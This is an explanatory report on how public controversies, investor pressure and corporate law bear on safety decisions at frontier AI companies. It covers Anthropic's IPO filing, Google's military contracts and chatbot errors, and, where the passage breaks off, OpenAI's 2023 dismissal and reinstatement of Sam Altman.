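# Public controversies, investor confidence and safety decisions at frontier AI companies

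## How frontier AI companies are valued, and how a controversy can cost them money

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, and xAI (Grok). All four have made public promises about safety and spend enormous sums on computing. Google can pay for this with profits from its other businesses. The others have had to raise money from outsiders, who generally expect a return.

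People disagree about whether investors make AI companies safer. Some expect a safety scandal to frighten investors and so push a company to behave better, while others think investors are the reason companies cut corners. Both views are hard to test because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no public share price in their early years. Outsiders could see only each company's valuation, which is its total worth based on the price investors last paid for its shares.

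### What the money is for, and who supplies it

The clearest view of the costs comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public on a stock exchange. Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Roughly four-fifths of that spending therefore went on work that customers were not yet paying for.

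Anthropic has promised to pay at least $475 billion to cloud companies, which own the data centres, and as much as $750 billion when leases on chips are included. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. In June, their contracted revenue came to about $10.8 billion, and many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Some of the computing agreements also require minimum payments regardless of demand. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic warned that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere, bring forward its debt repayments and endanger its access to computing.

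Cloud companies are both suppliers and investors. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, and holds an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A credit facility also becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Some of this money returns to Amazon, since Anthropic spends heavily on its data centres, and the interviewer in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described such financing deals as a recurring worry. Amazon could put pressure on Anthropic by withholding new money or delivering capacity slowly. It has little voting power, because "strategic business partners" mostly hold a class of non-voting shares, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out. A cloud company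 that put pressure on Anthropic would also be hurting one of its own largest customers. Chip makers are in much the same position, since they sell or lease the processors, sometimes buy shares in the companies that use them, and can send scarce chips to a rival.

Venture capital firms, mutual funds and other investment funds buy shares in funding rounds, which are negotiated sales of new shares in a private company. Anthropic's May 2026 round raised $65 billion. Funds can put pressure on a company mainly by threatening to stay out of the next round, or to join only on better terms. Employees take part of their pay in shares that they cannot easily sell, though companies sometimes let them sell some in a tender offer, an organised sale of existing shares to investors. Employees can put pressure on a company by threatening to resign.

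Public shareholders were the last group of investors to arrive. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to a fifth of the shares for ordinary savers. Public shareholders can sue and can sell their shares on any trading day.

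These threats matter more the sooner a company needs money. Tully found that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments even before its IPO. A company with that much can ignore an angry investor for far longer than one with six months of cash.

### The channels from controversy to value

The simplest way a controversy can reduce a company's value is by driving away customers. A hypothetical company might have annualised revenue of $25 billion (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) and be valued at $500 billion, or 20 times that revenue. If a scandal drives away a customer that spends $1 billion a year and the multiple stays the same, the company loses $20 billion of value, or 4%.

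Now suppose that revenue would have doubled to $50 billion that year without the scandal, but reaches only $49 billion. The valuation then rises to $980 billion rather than $1,000 billion. The scandal still cost the company $20 billion in value, but an outsider sees only that its valuation nearly doubled. These invented numbers are fairly realistic. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion was 20.5 times the $47 billion of annualised revenue it had announced. Anthropic's first-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. Growth that fast would hide the loss of almost any single customer.

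The most important assumption in the example is that the multiple stays constant. If the same scandal made investors willing to pay only 18 times revenue, the company's value would fall to $432 billion, a loss of nearly 14%, and most of that loss would come from the lower multiple rather than the lost customer. The multiple depends on what investors expect in the distant future. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion price required between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%, and that margins below 35% would cut the fair value by 70% or more. A controversy that changed investors' expectations for 2030 could therefore cost the company far more than one that only lost it some sales.

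Committed spending makes lost revenue hurt more, too. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion, about a tenth of its revenue. Had revenue come in a tenth lower while every cost stayed where it was, the profit would have vanished. (In practice some computing costs would have fallen along with usage.)

A company that loses government contracts may lose other customers too, because a government can influence other buyers. After Anthropic refused to permit certain military and surveillance uses of its models, the US Department of Defense designated it a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in government contracts. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay or drop purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s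 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

A company's accounts have no line for the cost of departing staff. Relatively few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals are glad to hire them. After a controversy, some may leave on principle and others because they expect their shares to lose value. These departures probably lead to a weaker model a year or two later, when nobody can confidently trace the weakness back to them.

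The cost of lawsuits and fines is somewhat easier to estimate. People harmed by a product can sue for damages, and shareholders can sue if they think the company misled them about a danger. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) noted in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that in 2025 AI accounted for over 40% of the securities class actions that a Stanford database groups under current trends. Insurance would normally cover some of the cost, but Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic incident any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity to pay.

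Controversy can lead to new regulation, which can raise costs or delay products. A company can apparently lose money this way by seeming too cautious as well as by seeming reckless. Anthropic told investors that its own safety stance might provoke "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

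Finally, a controversy can make it more expensive to raise capital. Suppose the hypothetical company wants to raise $50 billion. At a valuation of $500 billion before the new money, it gives investors a 9.1% stake (50 out of 550). If nervous investors will value it at only $400 billion, it has to give them 11.1% (50 out of 450), and the extra share comes from the existing owners. A company that has to raise money every year gives up extra equity each time while investors remain nervous.

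Much of the evidence for these channels comes from risk factors, the sections of a securities filing that warn investors what could harm the company. These warnings deserve some suspicion, partly because a long list of them is also a defence against later lawsuits. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn that policy changes could affect their business. Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. A risk factor is good evidence that the company's lawyers thought a loss was possible, but no evidence that the loss has happened.

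### When harm to other people becomes a cost to the company

A prospectus is written for people who might lose money on the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it offers little to everyone else and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for risks to the public. The gap is real, because a company can do great harm to outsiders without losing money if nobody makes it pay for the damage.

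Freiberg, Rogers and Serafeim (2019), in *How ESG Issues Become Financially Material to Corporations and Their Investors*, tried to describe how that gap closes. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance. Under US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would be likely to consider it important, and companies must take material issues into account in what they disclose. Freiberg and colleagues argue that an issue becomes material over time, in five stages.

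| Stage | What happens | Expected effect on share prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | Society tolerates the harm, or does not know its extent | None |
| Catalyst | Some companies push further for profit, or new information changes what the public will accept | Companies that push further may outperform |
| Stakeholder pressure | Media and campaigners react, mostly against particular offenders | The targeted companies probably fall |
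| Company response | Companies regulate themselves to regain trust and keep regulators away | Others in the industry may fall too; better performers may escape or gain |
| Regulation and innovation | New rules or new products settle a new balance | The issue affects every company's valuation |

This process can be slow. Reports of OxyContin abuse emerged in 2000, but the opioid's maker, Purdue Pharma, didn't file for bankruptcy until September 2019. Some issues never leave the first stage. For example, drug residues contaminate water supplies and ecosystems, but Freiberg and colleagues found that pharmaceutical companies had not been held accountable for it. They argue that materiality depends more on how the public perceives a harm than on how severe it is.

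Applied to AI, the framework predicts that a company can gain at the catalyst stage by taking more risk than its rivals. It also suggests that at the company response stage, a company may adopt new safety rules after a scandal to satisfy critics as cheaply as possible. But its makers generalised the framework from their eight years of work on disclosure standards in 77 industries. They acknowledge that it will not fit every issue, and they present its price effects as predictions. The framework can help in deciding where to look for financial costs, but it cannot establish that any particular AI company has incurred them.

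### Why private valuations are poor evidence

Comparing a private company's valuations before and after a controversy is a poor way to measure how much the controversy cost it.

Funding rounds are often many months apart, and in the meantime the company may have released a new model, signed a large customer and changed its strategy. Any of these could affect the price much more than a scandal does. The price is also negotiated among a few parties, some of whom already own shares and would like it to be higher.

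A company's headline valuation can mislead because it is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the number of all shares, as though every share were worth the same. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used legal filings to price each class of share separately at 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found that reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and that 14 of the companies were overvalued by more than 100%. The gap arises because the latest investors receive special protections. In the 2019 version of the paper, they reported that 15% of unicorns had guaranteed those investors a return in an IPO, 24% had given them a veto over an IPO at a lower price, and 30% had promised to pay them before all other investors.

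If a scandal makes investors unwilling to pay the old share price, a company can exploit this by keeping the price and offering them a guarantee. The headline valuation stays the same, but the ordinary shares, which employees mostly own, lose value. The study covers unicorns in general, and its averages may not apply to companies as large and sought-after as OpenAI or Anthropic, though they could still use the same tactic.

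Failed funding rounds are an even bigger gap in the evidence. A company that sounds out investors, gets a low offer and drops the idea has no reason to announce it. The public record therefore overrepresents successful rounds, and a study of completed rounds would tend to find that controversies do little harm even if they had stopped several deals.

Other figures give some indication of a company's value between funding rounds. Tender offers provide a price, though the company organises the sale and the sellers are its own staff. Registered investment funds that hold shares in private companies revalue them every quarter, but these values are the funds' estimates rather than prices from actual trades. Audited accounts can also be confusing. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because the company had become more valuable, which raised the recorded cost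 of its convertible notes.

### What a daily share price adds

Thousands of buyers and sellers set a listed company's share price every trading day, so a researcher can see how it moved within hours of the news. However, share prices also move a great deal for other reasons. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). On the first day of trading they opened at $111.50, for a valuation above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed just over $97, so the company's value fell by roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars between the open and the close, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

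An event study tries to strip out the market's part of such a move. The researcher first takes a stretch of ordinary trading days, usually several months, and estimates how the share tends to move with the market. That yields two numbers. Beta is the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%, and alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market stands still. Then, for the day of the news:

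abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Suppose a share falls 5% on the day of a scandal while the market falls 2%. With an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2, the market alone would explain a fall of 2.4%, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.6%. Whether that is meaningful depends on how much the share's abnormal return usually varies. If the standard deviation is two percentage points, an abnormal return of 2.6 points or more in either direction occurs by chance on about one day in five.

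Researchers often add an index of the company's industry to the calculation, but with AI this can distort the result. When Intel disclosed delays to its new chips in July 2020, shares in its rival AMD rose. An industry index that included AMD would have risen too, so the formula would have predicted a higher return for Intel and exaggerated its abnormal loss. Johannesson and colleagues, who are economic consultants, warn that AI news affects an even wider range of companies. After Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares fell at the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer. An event study would overstate the damage from a safety scandal if investors expected customers to switch to a rival, and understate it if they expected new rules for the whole industry, because the index would fall too. Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation without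 the affected rivals, using the market alone, or looking at prices minute by minute.

Event studies can also miss harm that builds up slowly. They measure what surprised investors in a short window, and a danger whose costs accumulate over many years may never clearly move the share price on any one day. Event studies also need a trading history. By 4 December 2026, Anthropic's shares had traded for eleven days, far too few to estimate a reliable beta.

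### What directors owe, and who can hold them to it

A controversy that costs a company no money might still change what it does, if its directors choose to act or someone can force them to. The directors' duties depend on the company's legal form and, for many large US companies, on Delaware law.

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued in the Delaware Court of Chancery that Meta's directors should also consider the harm Meta does to the rest of the economy, because most big investors hold shares across the economy and so that harm also hurts Meta's own shareholders. The court dismissed the case. Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta's board, wrote in *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024) that directors must maximise the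 long-term value of the company they serve.

*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that a board may choose to weigh its investors' wider interests because the business judgment rule protects it. Under that rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and without a personal stake. A board that delays a risky model can nearly always argue that a disaster would have hurt the company more than the delay did.

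A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's for-profit company, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls, is also a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company can accept lower profits for the sake of safety without claiming that the shareholders will gain.

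The statute's balancing requirement is weak, though. A director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve that decision. If directors have no conflict of interest, getting the balance wrong does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate provides otherwise, so a company can generally shield them from paying damages. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote that the corporate form "allows" a board to pursue all three aims, and that verb seems about right. They helped Anthropic add a trust that elects directors, which it would have needed less if the corporate form had been enough.

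The public benefit corporation form has also become easier to change. The 2017 version of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* had a section on certain amendments and mergers, covering special votes and the right of dissenting shareholders to have a court value their shares. The current version doesn't include that section.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to people affected by the company's products, so someone harmed by a chatbot would have to rely on other law, such as product liability. In an ordinary company, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf however few shares they own, according to a textbook on Open Casebook. In a public benefit corporation, shareholders who sue over the balance must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever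 is less.

That makes a large difference for Anthropic. At the May 2026 valuation, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion, so only a few very large investors could sue. Since the flotation, about 24,000 shares, valued at the offer price, have been enough. A small fund or a group of determined individuals could afford that many and sue, arguing that the board had spent too little or too much on safety.

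## Google: staff protests, chatbot errors and the Alphabet share price

Of the four best-known frontier AI companies, only Google has a parent company with a long trading history. Alphabet's shares have traded since 2004, so anyone can estimate how much market value it lost on a bad day. But Google can pay for its computing out of profits, so a falling share price puts less pressure on it than a failed funding round would put on OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2018, the pressure came from Google's own staff rather than from investors.

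### Project Maven and the AI principles

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools to Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that analysed drone footage. The Washington Times (2018) reported that by 4 April 2018 more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. The number of signatories later passed 4,000 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). More than a dozen employees resigned, according to press reports cited by Asaro, who backed the protest.

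On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract run until March 2019 and then lapse (Bloomberg, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018).

Six days later Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue. The main ones, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, were technologies "likely to cause overall harm", weapons whose "principal purpose" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. The words "principal purpose" left many military uses open, because a general-purpose tool used by an army is not obviously a weapon. Casilli (2018) pointed out at the time, in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, that Google still intended to work with the military.

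Giving in to staff protests over Maven cost Google little revenue. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2022 revenue of $283 billion. Google was probably more worried about losing engineers than the contract. Alphabet's shares ended 2018 down 0.8%, but a full-year return can't isolate the effect of such a small contract.

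### What the Bard error cost

In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google announced a rival chatbot called Bard. In an online advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink* (Valetkevitch, 2023) reported that Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% on 8 February, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.11%.

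To calculate the abnormal return, we need Alphabet's beta, which a University of Iowa analysis (2023) put at 1.15 that April. Alpha is tiny for a single day, so we can set it to zero.

expected return = 1.15 × −1.11% = −1.28%

abnormal return = −7.7% − (−1.28%) = −6.4%

Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value that day, of which roughly $83 billion was abnormal. The beta makes little difference because the market barely moved. A beta of 1 gives an abnormal return of −6.6%, and a beta of 1.3 gives −6.3%. The choice of index matters more. Communication services companies in the S&P 500 fell 4.1%, and subtracting that figure would leave an abnormal return of only −3.6%. But Alphabet is one of the largest companies in that group and its fall lowered the group's return, so the comparison would hide much of the loss.

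Daily prices cannot show how much of the −6.4% was due to the chatbot's wrong answer, because Google also held an event that day. Coulter and Bensinger wrote in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that the event "failed to dazzle", and that both it and the error fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

Alphabet's shares kept falling for a while. They were up 6.9% for the year on 18 February, according to the University of Maryland's *2023 YTD Percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks (Saturday, February 18)* (2023), but only 1.0% a week later, a further fall of about 5.5% in a week when the S&P 500 lost 2.6%. By 17 April the shares were at $108.87, slightly above their price before the error, and they returned 58% over the whole of 2023. The recovery suggests that investors soon stopped treating Bard as a sign of permanent decline, though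 the shares might have risen further without the error.

### What the Gemini dispute cost

A year later, Google's Gemini chatbot embarrassed the company again by producing inaccurate historical images, sometimes replacing white people with Black, Native American or Asian people. Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". Google paused Gemini's image generation of people on 22 February 2024 (Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*) and began restoring it in August 2024, starting with paying customers.

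The shares did not fall on the day of the pause. They rose 1.08%, in a week when the market reached record highs, and were almost flat the next day, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2024). The drop came on Monday 26 February, when they lost 4.44%. The S&P 500 slipped 19.27 points that day to 5,069.53, according to Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/26/2024* (2024). Using the same beta as before:

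market return = −19.27 ÷ 5,088.80 = −0.38%

expected return = 1.15 × −0.38% = −0.44%

abnormal return = −4.44% − (−0.44%) = −4.0%

From late January to late April 2024, Alphabet's daily returns had a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so a fall of this size was unusual. The shares moved by more than 4% on only three of the 64 trading days in that period. The other two were 31 January, when they fell 7.5% after quarterly results, and 18 March, when they rose 4.6%.

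One problem with this calculation is that the dispute had no single obvious event day, and choosing 26 February because the shares fell that day biases the result. A longer window is fairer. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* used figures for the four trading days after the pause, in which Alphabet lost 5.4% and the S&P 500 lost 0.3%. That gives an abnormal return of about −5%, so the loss doesn't depend on choosing 26 February, though some of it could be due to other news from the same week.

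Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, attributed Monday's fall in Alphabet's shares mainly to concern that problems like those with the pictures could make Google look like "an unreliable source for AI" and give competitors an opening just as people's search habits were about to change (Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*).

The shares reached a closing low of $131.40 on 6 March. They closed at $147.68 on 18 March, above their level before the Monday fall, and at $159.13 on 24 April.

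### The pledge that disappeared on results day

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue from its AI principles. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still on the website on 30 January. Google responded to questions by pointing to a blog post which argued that democracies should lead in AI development (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

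Alphabet published its quarterly results the same day, after the market had closed. The next day its shares fell by about 7%. It would be easy to put that fall next to the headlines about weapons and conclude that investors had punished Google for dropping its promise. But an event study can estimate only one number for the day, and at least two pieces of news contributed to it:

abnormal return = effect of the results + effect of dropping the pledge + effect of any other news

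Only the total fall in the share price is known, so the effect of dropping the pledge can't be separated from the other causes. It isn't even clear whether dropping it pushed the shares up or down, since some investors may have worried about scandal while others looked forward to more military sales. The results alone could have caused a fall this large. Google's cloud business had grown more slowly than investors hoped, and Alphabet planned about $75 billion of capital spending for the year. The shares also fell 7.5% after results on 31 January 2024, a day when Google didn't drop any pledge.

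Alphabet closed at about $206 on 4 February, its highest close of the month, according to StatMuse's *what was the highest price for alphabet inc class a last month* (2025). If investors heard about the pledge before the close, they did not seem to mind. If they heard afterwards, they were reading the results at the same time, which makes their reaction to the pledge hard to isolate.

### Shareholders vote and staff protest again

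Some shareholders objected to Google's military work. In one proposal at Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2025, they requested an independent report on how the company checks whether customers use its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes. The proposal won 4.50% of the vote, according to the *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas* from PRI, an investor network that tracks such proposals.

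A year later Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, campaigned for a related proposal on how governments and other customers use Google's data and cloud services. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), Zevin argued that without the old pledge, investors had "no objective metrics" for judging when Google would refuse a contract. It also said the charters of the board's oversight committees no longer mentioned civil and human rights. Zevin was concerned about harm to civilians, but much of its case was about risks to Alphabet, including lawsuits, staff unrest and Iranian threats against the company's sites in the Middle East. Alphabet replied that its existing policies and committees were sufficient. The proposal got 6.03% of the vote, according to PRI.

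Those percentages understate outside investors' support for the proposals. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, as TechGraph notes. If insiders held half the votes and all voted no, 6% support overall would mean about 12% support among other shareholders, which is still a clear defeat.

Staff had a better record of changing Google's decisions, and in 2026 they tried again. On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But The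 Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes this language as advisory, and Google cannot see what happens on classified networks. The government can also ask Google to adjust its safety filters.

The letter had gathered about a thousand signatures by early May, far fewer than in 2018. Nolan (2026) spoke to current and former staff for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* about why they had lost influence. Layoffs had made them easier to replace, and after Maven the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Some employees did not know about the deal.

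The contract's value probably doesn't explain why Google held firm. The Pentagon's earlier agreements with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, less than Google had once expected to earn from Maven every year (Reuters, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). Google's competitive position had changed more since 2018, when it could leave Maven and lose little. By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused them. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who organised an internal petition with over 250 signatures, feared that Google would give in to similar threats (Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, 2026).

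Other staff left after Turner. A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). The researcher Andreas Kirsch left in October, and told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Later that month, the research engineer Sofia Liguori quit over military work for the US and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

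The more famous departures don't clearly belong on this list. In August Demis Hassabis gave up his title as DeepMind's chief executive and became chairman, and news broke that the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes problems at DeepMind that had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Turner, who would have liked Dean to resign in protest, acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's exit to the deal.

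Google made only minor changes. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. In November, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), it reversed its position on gagging former staff, partly because of Liguori's campaign. The classified deal remains in place, and there is no sign that Google will restore the 2018 pledge.

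### Harm, or losing the race?

Investors seem to have cared much more about Google falling behind in AI than about it doing harm. Bard's mistake about a telescope hurt nobody, yet it coincided with one of the worst days of the year for Alphabet's shares. By contrast, the shares reached their record high on 13 May 2026 (Total Real Returns, 2026), about two weeks after the classified deal. Investors may not have liked the deal, but it evidently didn't alarm them enough to stop the rise.

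Alphabet's shares had their largest one-day fall ever on 29 October 2026, eight days after news of Liguori's resignation. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) put the fall at about 12%. Disappointing results are a much more plausible cause than the resignation. Alphabet had just reported earnings of $2.12 a share when analysts expected about $3.01 (TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026)), and its advertising sales had disappointed investors who were already worried about AI chatbots.

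This evidence is weaker than it looks. An abnormal return measures how far the shares moved, but the explanations come from journalists and analysts who have to produce them within hours. The military episodes are also poor tests of whether investors care about harm. The Maven contract was tiny, Google dropped the pledge on the day it reported results, and news of the classified deal leaked before Google confirmed it. Any harm from that deal will mostly fall on people who are neither Alphabet's customers nor its shareholders, and the public may never hear about it because the networks are classified.

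Harm and competitive weakness are also hard to separate with a chatbot, because unreliable answers are bad for users and also help rivals. A better test would be an AI failure that seriously hurt people without weakening Google's competitive position, but none of these episodes was one.

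## OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 was the first full test of whether a nonprofit board could control a company that needed billions of dollars from investors. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

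### How the nonprofit controlled the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors agreed to a maximum return, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in.

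The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that OpenAI's website also warned investors that they could lose everything and should consider their money a donation.

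The caps were not very strict, though. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining", according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. By January 2023 Microsoft had a target return of $92 billion on $13 billion of investment, about seven times its money. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that this target would grow by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, more than doubling in four years. This growth would leave less for the nonprofit the longer OpenAI took to pay.

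Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, which could choose the chief executive without asking Microsoft. Microsoft could block mergers, payouts to investors and changes to OpenAI's structure, but a Microsoft executive testified that it had never rejected a request (GeekWire). In November 2023 the directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

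### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, they told Altman that he was dismissed. Murati had told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes earlier. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned from the company that day. Several researchers resigned after him.

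The dismissal endangered an almost complete tender offer. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*), about three times the company's valuation in April (HRKatha). By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price (relayed by The Loadstar).

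Microsoft and other large investors pressed the board to reinstate Altman. As an alternative, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers by Saturday evening for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and that night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that it would cost roughly $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gave a figure of up to $29 billion.

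By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reversed its decision. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, and alleged that the board had said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). That remark horrified many people, but it was a fair reading of the agreements that investors and employees had signed. Sutskever expressed regret and also signed the letter. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the three independent directors still refused to give in.

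On Tuesday Altman exchanged messages with Microsoft executives about who might join a new board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella later testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his views (GeekWire).

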